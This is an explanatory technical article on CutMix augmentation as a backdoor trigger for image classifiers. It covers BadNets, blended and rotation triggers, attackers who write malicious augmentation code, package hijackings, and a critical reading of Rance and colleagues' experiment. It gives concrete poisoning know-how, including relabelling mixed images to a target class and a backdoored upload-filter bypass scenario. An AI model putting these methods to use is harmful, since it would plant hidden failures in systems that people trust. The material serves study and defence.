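# CutMix as a Backdoor Trigger: Label-Mixing Augmentation and the Threat Model for Poisoned Training Data

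## How CutMix mixes images and labels, and what a backdoor is

CutMix is a technique for training image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "dog". It pastes a rectangle from one training picture onto another and mixes their two labels in proportion to area. Its inventors designed it to improve accuracy, and it did. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an altered version can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular signal. In this attack, the signal was the cutting and mixing itself. Other researchers have proposed the ordinary version as a defence against poisoned training data.

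### Augmentation and when it runs

A classifier learns from labelled images, each usually stored with a single class. Before training, the software turns that class into a list of numbers, one per class, with 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others. The model takes an image and outputs a probability for every class. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch, and training often takes hundreds of epochs.

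Data augmentation alters images during training so that the model gets more variety than the dataset contains. Typical code loads an image into memory, then flips it left to right, crops it at random or shifts its colours. It draws new random settings each time, so the model receives a slightly different version of the image every epoch, while the images and labels on disk stay unchanged.

CutMix runs later than most of these steps. PyTorch's *How to use CutMix and MixUp*, a guide to a widely used training library, explains that flips and crops work on single images but CutMix needs a whole batch, so it runs either while the loader assembles the batch or just after. MosaicML's *CutMix*, the documentation for another library, places it immediately before the model receives the example. Either way, the mixed images exist for one training step and do not appear in the dataset folder.

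Most augmentation is label-preserving. For example, a rotated image of a cat should keep the label "cat". Rance and colleagues define augmentation as random transformations that leave an image's class intact. CutMix does not fit that definition because it is label-altering, meaning that the correct label for its output differs from the label of its input. Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, distinguish more explicitly between standard augmentations that keep the original label and mixing methods that assign a mixed one.

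CutMix changes an image's label because the pasted pixels come from a different image. Cutting and pasting alone does not require a label change. For example, *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) blends patches of an image back into the same image and keeps its label.

### The algorithm

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) defines the procedure for a first image A, with label y_A, and a partner image B, with label y_B. Both images are W pixels wide and H pixels high.

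1. Choose the partner. The code shuffles a copy of the batch and pairs each image with whatever lands in the same position. The partner is random and may well belong to the same class.
2. Draw the mixing weight λ, the share of the final picture that will belong to A. It comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and is symmetric around one half. Yun and colleagues set α to 1, which makes every value equally likely.
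3. Choose a box. Its centre falls anywhere in the image with equal probability, its width is W√(1 − λ) and its height is H√(1 − λ). The square roots are there because area is width times height: multiplied together, the two sides give (1 − λ)WH, so the box covers a share 1 − λ of the picture.
4. Trim off any part of the box that sticks out past the edge of the image.
5. Replace the pixels of A inside the box with the pixels of B from the same position.
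6. Recompute λ as the share of pixels that still belong to A, and set the new label to λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B.

The paper writes the pasting step as x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B. Here M is a mask with 0 inside the box and 1 outside it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. (Readers who check the pseudocode in the paper's appendix will find that it leaves W and H out of the box sides. This looks like a slip, since the equation in the main text has them.)

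If λ is 0.75 and the images are 32×32 pixels, as in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, each side of the box is √0.25 = 0.5 times the image's side, or 16 pixels. The box covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, or a quarter of the image. If A is a cat and B is a dog, the new label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog, with zero for the other eight classes. A label that splits its weight between classes like this is called a soft label.

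If the centre of that box is 4 pixels from the left edge and halfway down, 4 of the box's columns fall outside the picture, because the box reaches 8 pixels to either side of its centre. The part inside the picture is 12 by 16, or 192 pixels. The recomputed λ is 0.8125, so the label becomes roughly 0.81 cat and 0.19 dog. *CutMix data augmentation for image classification* (Nath, 2021), a worked example in code, applies the same correction to images of this size.

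About three in four 16-pixel boxes are trimmed, because a box fits whole only if its centre lies at least 8 pixels from every edge, which confines the centre to the middle quarter of the picture. Trimming can only shrink the pasted piece, so it tilts the mixture towards A. With α at 1, the partner image would fill half the picture on average if no box were trimmed, but the calculated average with trimming is about 32%. MosaicML notes more generally that the pasted area does not follow the Beta distribution exactly.

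The soft label then goes into the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, the loss on a mixed image is

−λ log p_A − (1 − λ) log p_B

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to the two classes. (This assumes that the classes differ. If A and B are both cats, the two weights add up to an ordinary label of 1 for cat.) The loss is smallest when p_A equals λ and p_B equals 1 − λ. Training therefore rewards a model that recognises both objects and reports them in proportion to area.

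However, the loss function accepts any set of label weights, so it does not enforce that proportion. The area rule holds only because the augmentation code computes the weights that way. Below, "honest CutMix" means CutMix as Yun and colleagues defined it, with labels mixed strictly by area.

Even without tampering, CutMix labels are approximate, because area only roughly measures content. *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used a segmentation model to mark the object in each training image, then counted how many object pixels from each source remained after mixing. The area-based weight differed from the object-based weight by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 17% of mixed images, one of the two classes received weight although none of its object was visible, usually because the pasted box contained only background and less often because it covered A's object completely.

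### Why people use it

CutMix grew out of two earlier methods. DeVries and Taylor's cutout, from *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), masks out a block of the image and keeps the label. Zhang and colleagues' *mixup* (2017) blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

Yun and colleagues liked that cutout stops a model from relying on one telltale part of an object, such as a dog's head, but objected that the model learns nothing from the blanked-out pixels. Mixup uses every pixel, but they found its overlaid images unnatural and locally ambiguous. They designed CutMix to avoid both problems by filling the hole with a piece of another photograph.

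In 2019, CutMix reduced the error of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 23.68% to 21.40% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Much stronger classifiers exist now, but this improvement explains why the method spread.

The soft label accounts for much of the benefit. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, Yun and colleagues kept the pasting and changed the labelling rule:

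| Training method | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| No CutMix | 16.45% |
| CutMix, whole label to the larger piece | 15.89% |
| CutMix, label always split half and half | 15.17% |
| CutMix, label split by area | 14.47% |

Labeling each mixed image with only the class of its larger piece removed more than two thirds of the improvement from CutMix, so a user who wants the full improvement has to let CutMix rewrite the labels.

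CutMix is still in routine use. The ImageNet training recipe in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) applies either mixup or CutMix to each batch, with equal probability, and the paper cites this as established practice. CutMix does not always beat ordinary single-image augmentation, however. When Bassam and colleagues compared augmentations on four compact vision transformers, a newer type of network, CutMix was about one percentage point more accurate on the largest but almost two points less accurate on the smallest.

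### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input carries a trigger. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, tests it on some private images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. *BadNets* examines whether the trainer could plant a backdoor that this test would miss.

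Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in ordinary images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the bright pixel to the copies, gave the copies a label they chose, and trained an otherwise normal network on the enlarged dataset.

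A copied "7" with the pixel and the label "3" looks like any other 7 except in the corner. The network can fit both the copies and the originals only by treating the pixel as decisive, so it learns to do that. Gu and colleagues inspected the first layer of a network trained on a related version of the attack and found filters that seemed dedicated to detecting the trigger.

The experiment covered all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for a customer to notice. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still succeeded when the doctored copies made up only 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but reduced accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

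A digit reader with a backdoor is hardly a menace, so they moved on to American traffic signs. The trigger was now a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the false label on stop signs was "speed limit". With a yellow square as the sticker, the network misread 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs slipped only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Then they stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

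The usual vocabulary for such attacks maps easily onto this case. The target class is the class that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "speed limit". Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the two standard measurements as probabilities over test images. Writing f for the model, x for an image, y for its true label and T for the operation that adds the trigger:

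- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, which is to say ordinary accuracy on images without the trigger.
- Attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) is the target class.

An attacker wants high clean accuracy so that the model passes the customer's test, and a high attack success rate so that the backdoor works reliably.

The attack success rate should be compared with the rate for a model trained without the attack, because that rate can be well above zero. If the test set has ten equally common classes and includes images from the target class, a model that ignores the trigger and classifies every image correctly will still score 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

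T can also take forms other than a sticker or a pixel. Abbasi and colleagues list several families of trigger, including faint patterns spread over the whole image, natural features such as a pair of glasses, and transformations such as warping. A CutMix trigger, in which a cut-and-mixed image activates the backdoor, is most like the transformations. The partner image can differ from one input to the next, so there may be no fixed pattern of pixels to look for.

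### Dirty labels and clean labels

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning the altered images carry a wrong label. Someone browsing the training set might notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit" even if they overlook the sticker.

In a clean-label attack, every altered image keeps its correct label. Turner, Tsipras and Madry showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that this can work. In their illustration, the poisoned images are all labelled "bird" and plainly show birds, so a person who checks labels against pictures will find nothing wrong. The researchers altered each image slightly to make it harder to classify, which leaves the trigger as the easier clue for the model to learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors as separate classes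 of attack.

Both definitions assume that an image has one correct label, which fits CutMix poorly. For the cat image with a quarter of its area replaced by part of a dog image, the correct label under the area rule is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. Any other label is then dirty, including 1.0 for "aeroplane" and 1.0 for "cat". Most people would find 1.0 for "cat" reasonable, and if the pasted quarter showed only lawn, it would describe the picture better than the area-rule label.

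## Who can plant a backdoor: the dataset supplier and the author of augmentation code

CutMix and BadNets alter pixels in the same way: both replace part of an image with something else. One formula covers both.

x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ t

As before, x is the original image and M is the mask, which is 0 where the new content t goes. If x shows a stop sign and t is a yellow square, x′ shows a stop sign with a sticker on it. If x shows a cat and t is a photograph of a dog, x′ is a CutMix image.

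Researchers already write patch triggers like this. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines the BadNets trigger as the same masked replacement, except that its mask is 1 where the pattern goes. Rance and colleagues use the formula for a fixed pattern in another of their attacks. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader definition in which the pattern can be constant, random or dependent on the image. If the random pattern is a photograph from the training set, the result is CutMix.

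The two remaining differences are the pasted content and the label. BadNets pastes the same pattern into every poisoned image, while CutMix pastes in different photographs, so the mixed images have only the mixing in common. A network with a CutMix trigger presumably detects something like the straight edges of the box or the sudden change of scene across them.

As for the label, BadNets gives every altered image the target class, while honest CutMix divides the label between the two images by area.

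(The box also moves around in CutMix, whereas the BadNets pixel stayed in one corner. But patch triggers can move too. One attack in the library of Pang and colleagues places its pattern at random positions during training.)

An attacker who starts from standard CutMix only has to change the label rule. Suppose a patch from a dog image replaces a quarter of a cat image. Standard CutMix labels the result 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. If the attacker's target class is "aeroplane", the altered version labels it 1.0 aeroplane. If the target class is "dog", the altered version raises the dog weight from 0.25 to 1. Rance and colleagues found that the backdoor worked whether the partner image came from the target class or another class.

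Their altered code does this to a random share of the images in each batch and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model also learns its normal task.

### Blended and rotated triggers

Mixup has a malicious counterpart as well. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, took a fixed picture k and blended it over the whole of each poisoned image:

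x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

In the common formula, M is 1 − α at every pixel instead of 0 at some pixels and 1 at others. This is also the arithmetic of mixup, except that the second image never changes. In one case, the second image was a picture of Hello Kitty. Every poisoned image got the target label.

The attack targeted a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding 115 blended images to the training set produced an attack success rate above 80%. The success rate rose with the blend ratio α, so an attacker could keep the trigger picture faint in the training images, where someone might notice it, and make it stronger in the images used later to trigger the backdoor.

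Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, used rotation as the trigger, without pasting anything into the image. They turned images by a fixed angle and gave them the target label. Photographs of stop signs are nearly always upright, so a network can learn a separate rule for tilted ones without getting worse at ordinary signs. In one test on German traffic signs, they added four stop signs, turned by 45 degrees and labelled as a speed limit of 20, to a training set of about 39,000 images. The trained network classified 69% of stop signs turned by 45 degrees as that speed limit.

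Rotating a digital image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, and the network might have learned to detect those instead of the angle. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues rotated larger images and then cropped them. It is similarly hard to tell what a network has learned from a CutMix trigger, because the pasted box adds edges and a foreign object while also hiding part of the original image.

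| Operation | Pasted content | Label rule | Does the user expect the label to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | A fixed pattern in a small area | Target class | No |
| Blended trigger | A fixed picture, spread over the whole image | Target class | No |
| Rotation trigger | None | Target class | No |
| Honest CutMix | A rectangle from another training image | Both classes, in proportion to area | Yes |
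| Altered CutMix | A rectangle from another training image | Target class | Yes |

A function that rotates images should not change labels, so if it does, there is a bug or an attack. CutMix changes labels by design, so to detect tampering a user would have to check the new label against the area rule.

### What each attacker can reach

The same poisoned example can come from a data supplier, a writer of augmentation code, or someone who trains the model for a customer, but these attackers have very different powers.

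| Attacker | Can alter | Can see | What an inspector of the stored dataset finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset supplier | Images and often labels, before training | Their own contributions, and perhaps some details of the model | The altered images and any wrong labels |
| Author of augmentation code | Images and labels in memory, during training | Usually nothing, since the code runs on someone else's computer | Nothing wrong |
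| Outsourced trainer | Data, labels, loss function and settings | Everything | Nothing wrong in the customer's copy |

The outsourced trainer is the attacker in BadNets, a scenario Guo and colleagues call "full control". The trainer can poison the data and rewrite the loss function to make the backdoor easier to learn. The customer receives a finished model and can only test it, monitor its inputs and outputs and, in some cases, examine its weights. If the customer supplied the training data, inspecting it again will not help, because the trainer may have used a different version.

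The dataset supplier has what Guo and colleagues call "partial control". Someone else trains the model, and the attacker interferes with the collection of images and sometimes with the labelling. For example, the attacker might post poisoned pictures online and wait for a company to collect them. Chen and colleagues considered an insider, such as a member of the team that gathers face images for an office badge system. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The attack that used the fewest poisoned images needed only five among 600,000 to make the system mistake one particular face for someone else's.

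However, those images have to be in the dataset, where the trainer can inspect them. Guo and colleagues consider wrong labels so easy to spot that dirty-label attacks by a supplier usually assume nobody is checking. That seems to slightly overstate how easily people checking by hand would find five images in 600,000, but automated filters can also search for them.

The author of augmentation code does not fit well into either scenario, because the trainer is honest and the dataset is clean. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that many organisations train on their own premises with their own private data, which makes both a malicious supplier and a malicious trainer unlikely. Such an organisation still runs other people's code. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, judges that poisoned code has the most potential victims, because many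 projects share the same low-level libraries. A presentation by Vassilev of NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability from control of the training set or the model.

Before Rance and colleagues, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studied an attacker who can only write code. The attack is in the code that computes the loss. During training, this code copies the current images, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them false labels. It then combines the loss on the original images with the loss on the altered copies. Because the attacker does not run the training and cannot adjust the balance between the two losses by trial and error, the code calculates the balance from the model's gradients as it runs.

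The attack through loss code is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the code running or the finished model. Someone who writes a CutMix function is in much the same position but has even less information to use, because an augmentation routine normally receives only images and perhaps labels, while loss code handles the model's outputs. Rance and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker cannot observe the model.

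They concede that most augmentations do not need access to labels, but argue that this is not much of an obstacle, since programmers often implement augmentation as a wrapper around the whole dataset, labels included. CutMix does not present this obstacle at all, because its code has to receive the labels and return new ones.

The code author also has less reason than the supplier to limit the number of poisoned images. Chen and colleagues used as few as possible because each one might attract attention, but malicious augmentation code can alter a share of every training batch without adding files to the disk. As in BadNets, the attacker must still keep the model accurate on ordinary images.

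An attacker who writes augmentation code without seeing the training data may not know what the target class represents, because the code usually receives classes as numbers. Rance and colleagues targeted class 0, which is "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10 but could be anything in a company's private dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that their attacker at least knows the task and the general kind of data. That assumption is reasonable for someone targeting a particular firm, but less so for someone who tampers with a public library without knowing who will use it.

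Even a perfect inspection of the stored dataset would miss a backdoor planted through the augmentation code, so an inspector has to read that code or capture its output.

Ordinary software tests may not help much either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests of the loss code in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories checked only the dimensions of the resulting array, not its values. Altered CutMix would pass such a test because its images have the right size and its labels have one number per class, and those numbers even add up to 1.

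### Getting a mixed image to the model

Training only plants the backdoor. To use it, the attacker has to submit a mixed image to the finished model.

Some backdoors do not require this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built one into a text classifier that rated reviews as positive whenever they contained a certain name, so the attacker could wait for people to write about that person. Other triggers work on physical objects, like the Post-it note on the stop sign. Wu and colleagues triggered theirs by turning a real stop sign. When they trained a network with signs turned by 90 degrees, the attack succeeded at least half the time at any angle from about 75 to 110 degrees.

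Blended triggers are less convenient because the attacker must alter the entire image at test time. Chen and colleagues noted that this may not be feasible in the real world, so they also developed triggers that a person could wear, such as a pair of glasses.

The most plausible victim of a CutMix backdoor is a service that accepts uploads, because the trigger is easy to apply to a digital file and hard to apply to anything else. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block forbidden pictures, and the target class is "allowed". The attacker pastes a rectangle from another photograph onto a forbidden picture and uploads the result. If the backdoor works, the filter lets the upload through with most of the forbidden picture still visible. The attacker needs no special pattern and can use any image editor.

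A camera on a car or at an office door takes its own pictures, but an attacker could perhaps hold up a printed photograph to cover a rectangle of the scene. Rance and colleagues tested only digital images, so there is no evidence on whether this would work.

The CutMix attack also has no particular pattern that the attacker could keep secret. Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that only the attacker knew, so that nobody else could use the backdoor, and they measured whether similar but wrong triggers activated it. People often upload collages and screenshots, and some of these might activate a CutMix backdoor by accident. That would make the backdoor less valuable to the attacker and more likely to be discovered.

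Finally, the code author has to find a model to attack. Someone who tampers with a public library may affect many models but will not necessarily know who trained them, where they are running or whether they accept uploads. The attack is more practical for someone with a victim already in mind, such as a contractor who writes code for a company with a public upload service.

### Copied code and hijacked packages

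Developers routinely copy CutMix code from one library to another. Kornia, an open-source vision library, credits the CutMix inventors' repository. *Mixup and CutMix* (2022), from the AI chip maker Cerebras, begins with a note that it is "borrowed from the PyTorch repo". A later comment refers to page 12 of the CutMix paper, "with minor corrections on typos", presumably including the missing W and H in the paper's pseudocode. The Cerebras code also pairs each image with its neighbour in the batch instead of shuffling as the paper does, because this is faster.

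Kornia's documentation also contains what looks like an honest mistake in the label rule. λ usually means the first image's share of the mixed picture, but Kornia's code calculates it as the partner image's share. In the worked example, 4 of 9 pixels come from the partner, and the code returns 0.4444. The label formula that the documentation suggests still multiplies the first image's class by λ and the partner's class by 1 − λ, which swaps the two weights. For a picture that is three-quarters cat and one-quarter dog, the formula gives a label of 0.25 cat and 0.75 dog.

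This is a wrong label rule in the public documentation of an established library, not an attack, and it would not create a backdoor. But it suggests that users cannot count on someone else having checked. Checking would not take long, since only a few lines of the Cerebras version deal with labels. Rance and colleagues worry that people add external augmentation code to their training without reading it.

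A company that copies an augmentation function into its own code will not receive malicious updates later made to the original. But if the function was already malicious when the company copied it, cleaning up the original library will not fix the copy.

Attackers have repeatedly hijacked machine-learning packages. In December 2024, one hijacked Ultralytics, a vision package with about 61 million downloads. PyPI, the index that distributes most Python packages, reports in its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attacker tampered with a cache the project used to build its releases. The project's own publishing system then released two malicious versions. The developers released clean versions, but the attacker uploaded two more malicious ones, apparently with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

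The later pair of versions had no matching activity in the source repository. Someone who carefully read the code on GitHub before installing them would have found nothing wrong, just as someone who inspects the stored dataset finds nothing wrong when the attack is in the augmentation.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that three of the four versions installed a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The other sent the attacker a list of the victim's files and the environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. Some users learned that something was wrong when Google Colab, a cloud computing service, banned them for suspected abuse. Schulz and colleagues concluded that reports of malicious Ultralytics models were false alarms.

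In the first two versions, the attacker edited the Python file that defines the package's main model class. Someone with that access could presumably have edited code that prepares training images instead.

There were several more cases in 2026:

- In April, attackers released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework that runs the training loop on its users' behalf. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), describes code that harvested credentials. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that the code also published infected versions of packages.
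- In October it was the turn of LiteLLM, which connects software to language models. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe a payload that stole credentials and loaded further code from a remote source. According to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers used compromised GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.
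- In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and pushed two versions in about half an hour. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that the malware stole logins.

PyPI recommends that projects fix the exact version of each package they use and verify it with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. This keeps a hijacked new release from being installed unnoticed, but it does not help if the chosen version was malicious from the start.

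These incidents make the delivery route in Rance and colleagues' threat model realistic, but they do not show that anyone has used it to tamper with training. The reported payloads stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency, and no attacker is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a model through augmentation code. One likely reason is that attackers can profit from stolen passwords immediately, but from a backdoor only if they later find an affected model and have something to gain from fooling it.

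Such an attack may also have happened without anyone noticing. A cryptocurrency miner can be detected by the computing power it uses, and credential theft by the data it sends out of the victim's network. An altered label rule needs no network connection and almost no extra computation, and the resulting model can still score well on ordinary test images.

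## The experiment that used CutMix itself as the trigger

The direct evidence that a CutMix trigger works comes from one experiment, which Rance and colleagues released in 2022 and presented at a workshop on backdoors in 2023. CutMix is one of five image operations in their "simple transform" attack. The paper also covers two more elaborate attacks, one using an image generator and the other using AugMix, which chains simple transformations.

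The CutMix backdoor worked more than 99% of the time on small colour photographs and 81% to 84% of the time on handwritten digits. The experiment did not include CutMix used as ordinary augmentation, and the paper omits several settings that affect how to interpret these results.

### The procedure

The altered augmentation function receives a batch of labeled images. For each image, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most a threshold p, the function applies the trigger transformation and changes the label to class 0. Otherwise, it leaves the image and label unchanged. On average, a fraction p of each batch therefore carries the trigger.

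If p is 0.1 and the batch has 128 images, the function will alter about 13 of them. It chooses images at random again every epoch, so over 300 epochs it will alter any given image about 30 times and leave it alone about 270 times. If the image shows a cat and class 0 is "aeroplane", the network gets the plain cat labelled "cat" about 270 times and the cat with a rectangle from another image labelled "aeroplane" about 30 times. The cat appears in both cases, so only the rectangle can explain the change of label.

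This resembles BadNets, where the same handwritten 7 appeared with and without a bright pixel. But the altered copies in BadNets were fixed before training, so a network could in principle memorise them. CutMix can produce a new mixture each time, with a different partner image and box, which leaves little to memorise and should make the network more likely to learn a general rule about mixed images.

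Rance and colleagues trained two versions of the CutMix backdoor. The partner image always came from class 0 in the first version and from some other class in the second. Both versions gave the mixture the full label of class 0, so whatever else a mixed image contained, its loss was −log p₀, where p₀ is the probability that the network gives to class 0.

They used three standard datasets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
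|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Image size | 28×28, greyscale | 32×32, colour | 32×32, colour |
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Class 0 | The digit 0 | Aeroplane | Apple |
| Network | Small, with two convolutional layers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
| Batch size | 4,069 | 128 | 128 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
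| Other augmentation | None mentioned | Random horizontal flips and shifts | Random horizontal flips and shifts |

The MNIST batch size is probably a typo for 4,096. Every network trained for 300 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve.

### The results

The next table shows the attack success rate and clean accuracy on each dataset, with the change in clean accuracy from the baseline in brackets. Rates and accuracies are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

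| Trigger | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 success | MNIST clean | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 9.84 | 10.08 | 2.33 | 99.25 | 94.43 | 78.13 |
| Vertical flip | 98.51 | 98.73 | 91.94 | 98.76 (−0.49) | 92.46 (−1.97) | 74.97 (−3.16) |
| Rotation by 45° | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.15 (−0.10) | 94.66 (+0.23) | 77.45 (−0.68) |
| Colour inversion | 100.00 | 98.96 | 95.91 | 99.27 (+0.02) | 94.05 (−0.38) | 77.54 (−0.59) |
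| Gaussian blur | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.22 (−0.03) | 94.37 (−0.06) | 77.45 (−0.68) |
| CutMix, partner from class 0 | 80.78 | 99.34 | 99.33 | 98.83 (−0.42) | 94.43 (0.00) | 77.44 (−0.69) |
| CutMix, partner from another class | 84.16 | 99.48 | 99.23 | 98.69 (−0.56) | 94.56 (+0.13) | 77.49 (−0.64) |

These signs come from the workshop version. In the 2022 version, Rance and colleagues left out the minus signs for blur and for CutMix with a class-0 partner on CIFAR-100, which makes two small losses look like gains.

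On the two colour datasets, both versions of CutMix were more reliable triggers than vertical flips or colour inversion, but slightly less reliable than rotation and blur. If the tests covered all 10,000 test images, 52 to 77 mixtures per test failed to trigger the backdoor.

Clean accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the two CutMix networks matched or slightly beat the baseline. On CIFAR-100, they scored 0.69 and 0.64 points lower, but rotation, inversion and blur lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Because such different operations produced such similar drops, the cause is probably something they share, such as each altered image replacing an ordinary one in the batch. The baseline network may also have scored slightly high by chance.

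Vertical flips did worst on the photographs. Rance and colleagues attribute this to flips being harder to detect. That seems right, because an apple or a plate looks much the same upside down, so the network sometimes has little evidence that the image was flipped.

In their workshop slides, Rance and colleagues say that the success rate is close to 100% in most cases and that clean accuracy changes by less than 1%. This is a fair summary of the table, but the two CutMix results on MNIST have the lowest success rates in it. The main text of the workshop paper shows only the CIFAR-100 results for this attack, and the MNIST results are in the appendix.

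### Why the partner's class matters

The second version of the attack is better evidence for a backdoor than the first.

In the first version, the pasted rectangle shows part of a class-0 object, so the label "class 0" is partly correct. For example, if part of an aeroplane (class 0) is pasted over three quarters of a cat picture, ordinary CutMix would label the image 0.75 aeroplane, and a well-trained model with no backdoor would predict "aeroplane".

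Measuring how much of the 99.34% is due to the backdoor would require giving the same mixtures to a clean model and counting how often it predicts "aeroplane". The paper does not report this. It gives one baseline success rate per dataset for all the triggers, although a clean model would surely respond differently to an upside-down cat than to a cat with an aeroplane pasted on it.

The baseline figures look more like results on ordinary images. The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros among its 10,000 digits, and an accurate network would answer "0" about 9.8% of the time. The table has 9.84%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding share is 10% and the table has 10.08%. (CIFAR-100 does not fit so neatly. Only 1% of its test images are apples, but the table has 2.33%.)

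A rough calculation can stand in for the missing control. With the standard CutMix settings, including trimming at the edges, the partner image fills more than half of the picture about 18% of the time. A clean model that always predicted the class that filled more of the picture would therefore give the attacker's answer for about 18% of mixtures with a class-0 partner. If a tenth of the first images were also from class 0, as in the whole CIFAR-10 test set, it would do so for about 26%.

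That is far below 99%, so the first version probably did plant a backdoor. But real networks do not classify pictures by area, and a clean one might well recognise a conspicuous aeroplane in a corner. The calculation also assumes standard box sizes. If the boxes in the experiment usually covered 90% of the picture, a 99% success rate would be unsurprising even without a backdoor.

The second version mostly avoids this problem. When a piece of a dog covers part of a cat, the picture contains no aeroplane, so "aeroplane" is wrong whatever the size of the box. A clean model should almost never give that answer unless the first image was an aeroplane, which is true of 10% of CIFAR-10 test images. On CIFAR-100, only 1% of test images are apples. The network must therefore have learned to respond to some sign of the pasting, because recognising what is in the picture cannot produce success rates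 of 99.48% and 99.23%.

The two versions had very similar success rates on the colour datasets, which suggests that the partner's class made little difference to how easily the network learned the backdoor. The two networks may still have learned different things. Every altered image used to train the first network contained a piece of a class 0 image, so that network may have learned to look for a piece of aeroplane inside another picture. Training on one kind of partner and testing on the other would be a simple way to find out, but the paper reports no such test.

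The workshop paper's main table includes only one CutMix result, 99.33%, from the version with a class-0 partner. The appendix has better evidence.

### No honest CutMix in the training data

In this experiment, untouched images kept their correct labels, and every mixed image was labelled class 0 regardless of its contents. The network could therefore fit the mixed images' labels just by detecting that the images were mixed.

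This makes the task much easier than in a program that really uses CutMix. Someone who installs a CutMix function expects it to mix many images and give them soft labels. If the malicious function also did that, the network would receive similar mixtures with conflicting labels.

The loss function shows what would happen. Let r be the share of mixed images with the false label, and suppose that nothing else distinguishes them from the honest ones. For a mixture of classes A and B, neither of which is class 0, the loss is smallest when the network gives these probabilities:

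- class 0: r
- class A: (1 − r)λ
- class B: (1 − r)(1 − λ)

Class 0 is the top prediction only if r is larger than the probability of each of the other two classes. For a picture that is three-quarters cat and one-quarter dog, r must be above 3/7, or about 43%. If only 10% of mixtures had the false label, the network's best output would be about 68% cat, 22% dog and 10% aeroplane, so it would predict "cat" and the backdoor would fail.

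In the experiment, r was 100%, so every mixed image had the attacker's label. The results show that a network can learn mixing as a trigger under that condition, but not that a few falsely labeled images hidden among correctly labeled CutMix images would be enough.

The attacker could leave out honest mixing altogether, as in the experiment, but the user would then lose the accuracy gain that is the reason for installing CutMix. In its inventors' tests on CIFAR-100, honest CutMix reduced the error by about two percentage points, although with a different network. The altered version increased the error by 0.64 to 0.69 points, so a user who compared accuracy with and without the function would find that it did not help.

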